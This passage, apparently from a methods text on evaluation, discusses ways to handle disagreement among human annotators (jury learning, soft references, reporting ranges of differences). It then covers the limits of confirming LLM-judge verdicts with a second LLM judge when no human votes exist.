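Keeping every annotator's labels is the most flexible option, because a researcher can calculate any of the other references from them later. It also lets the researcher choose whose judgments count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) developed jury learning, in which a classifier's developer specifies which groups of people should determine its predictions and in what proportions. For example, a developer might give women and Black people more seats on a jury about online harassment because they are common targets. According to Stanford's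 HAI research institute, juries chosen by content moderators changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. The choice of jury is open to dispute, but so is a majority vote, since its result depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator.

Soft references did well on some measures of hate speech rationales and worse on others. They also would not show the reversal in the film example. With five annotators from each group, "superb" has a weight of 1 and the other four marked words have 0.5 each, so X and Y tie again because each captures half of the total weight.

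Reporting a separate range for each method can also hide the reversal. Methods X and Y both score between 0.40 and 0.80 depending on the group, so the researcher needs to report the range of the difference between them, which runs from −0.40 to +0.40. Separate ranges can also make a consistent ranking look uncertain. If strict annotators give two methods 0.30 and 0.40, and generous ones give them 0.60 and 0.70, the ranges overlap heavily even though the second method scores higher with both groups.

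When no human labels are available, researchers sometimes check a result by repeating it with a second LLM judge. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a statistically significant preference. One judge, Luna, reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions matched the votes. When Han and Kim required a second judge, Haiku, to agree, 7 of the remaining 8 conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite gained nothing, because each matched the votes on 22 of the 23 pairs and both were wrong on the same one. Without human votes, a researcher would not know whether a second judge was removing errors or repeating them.
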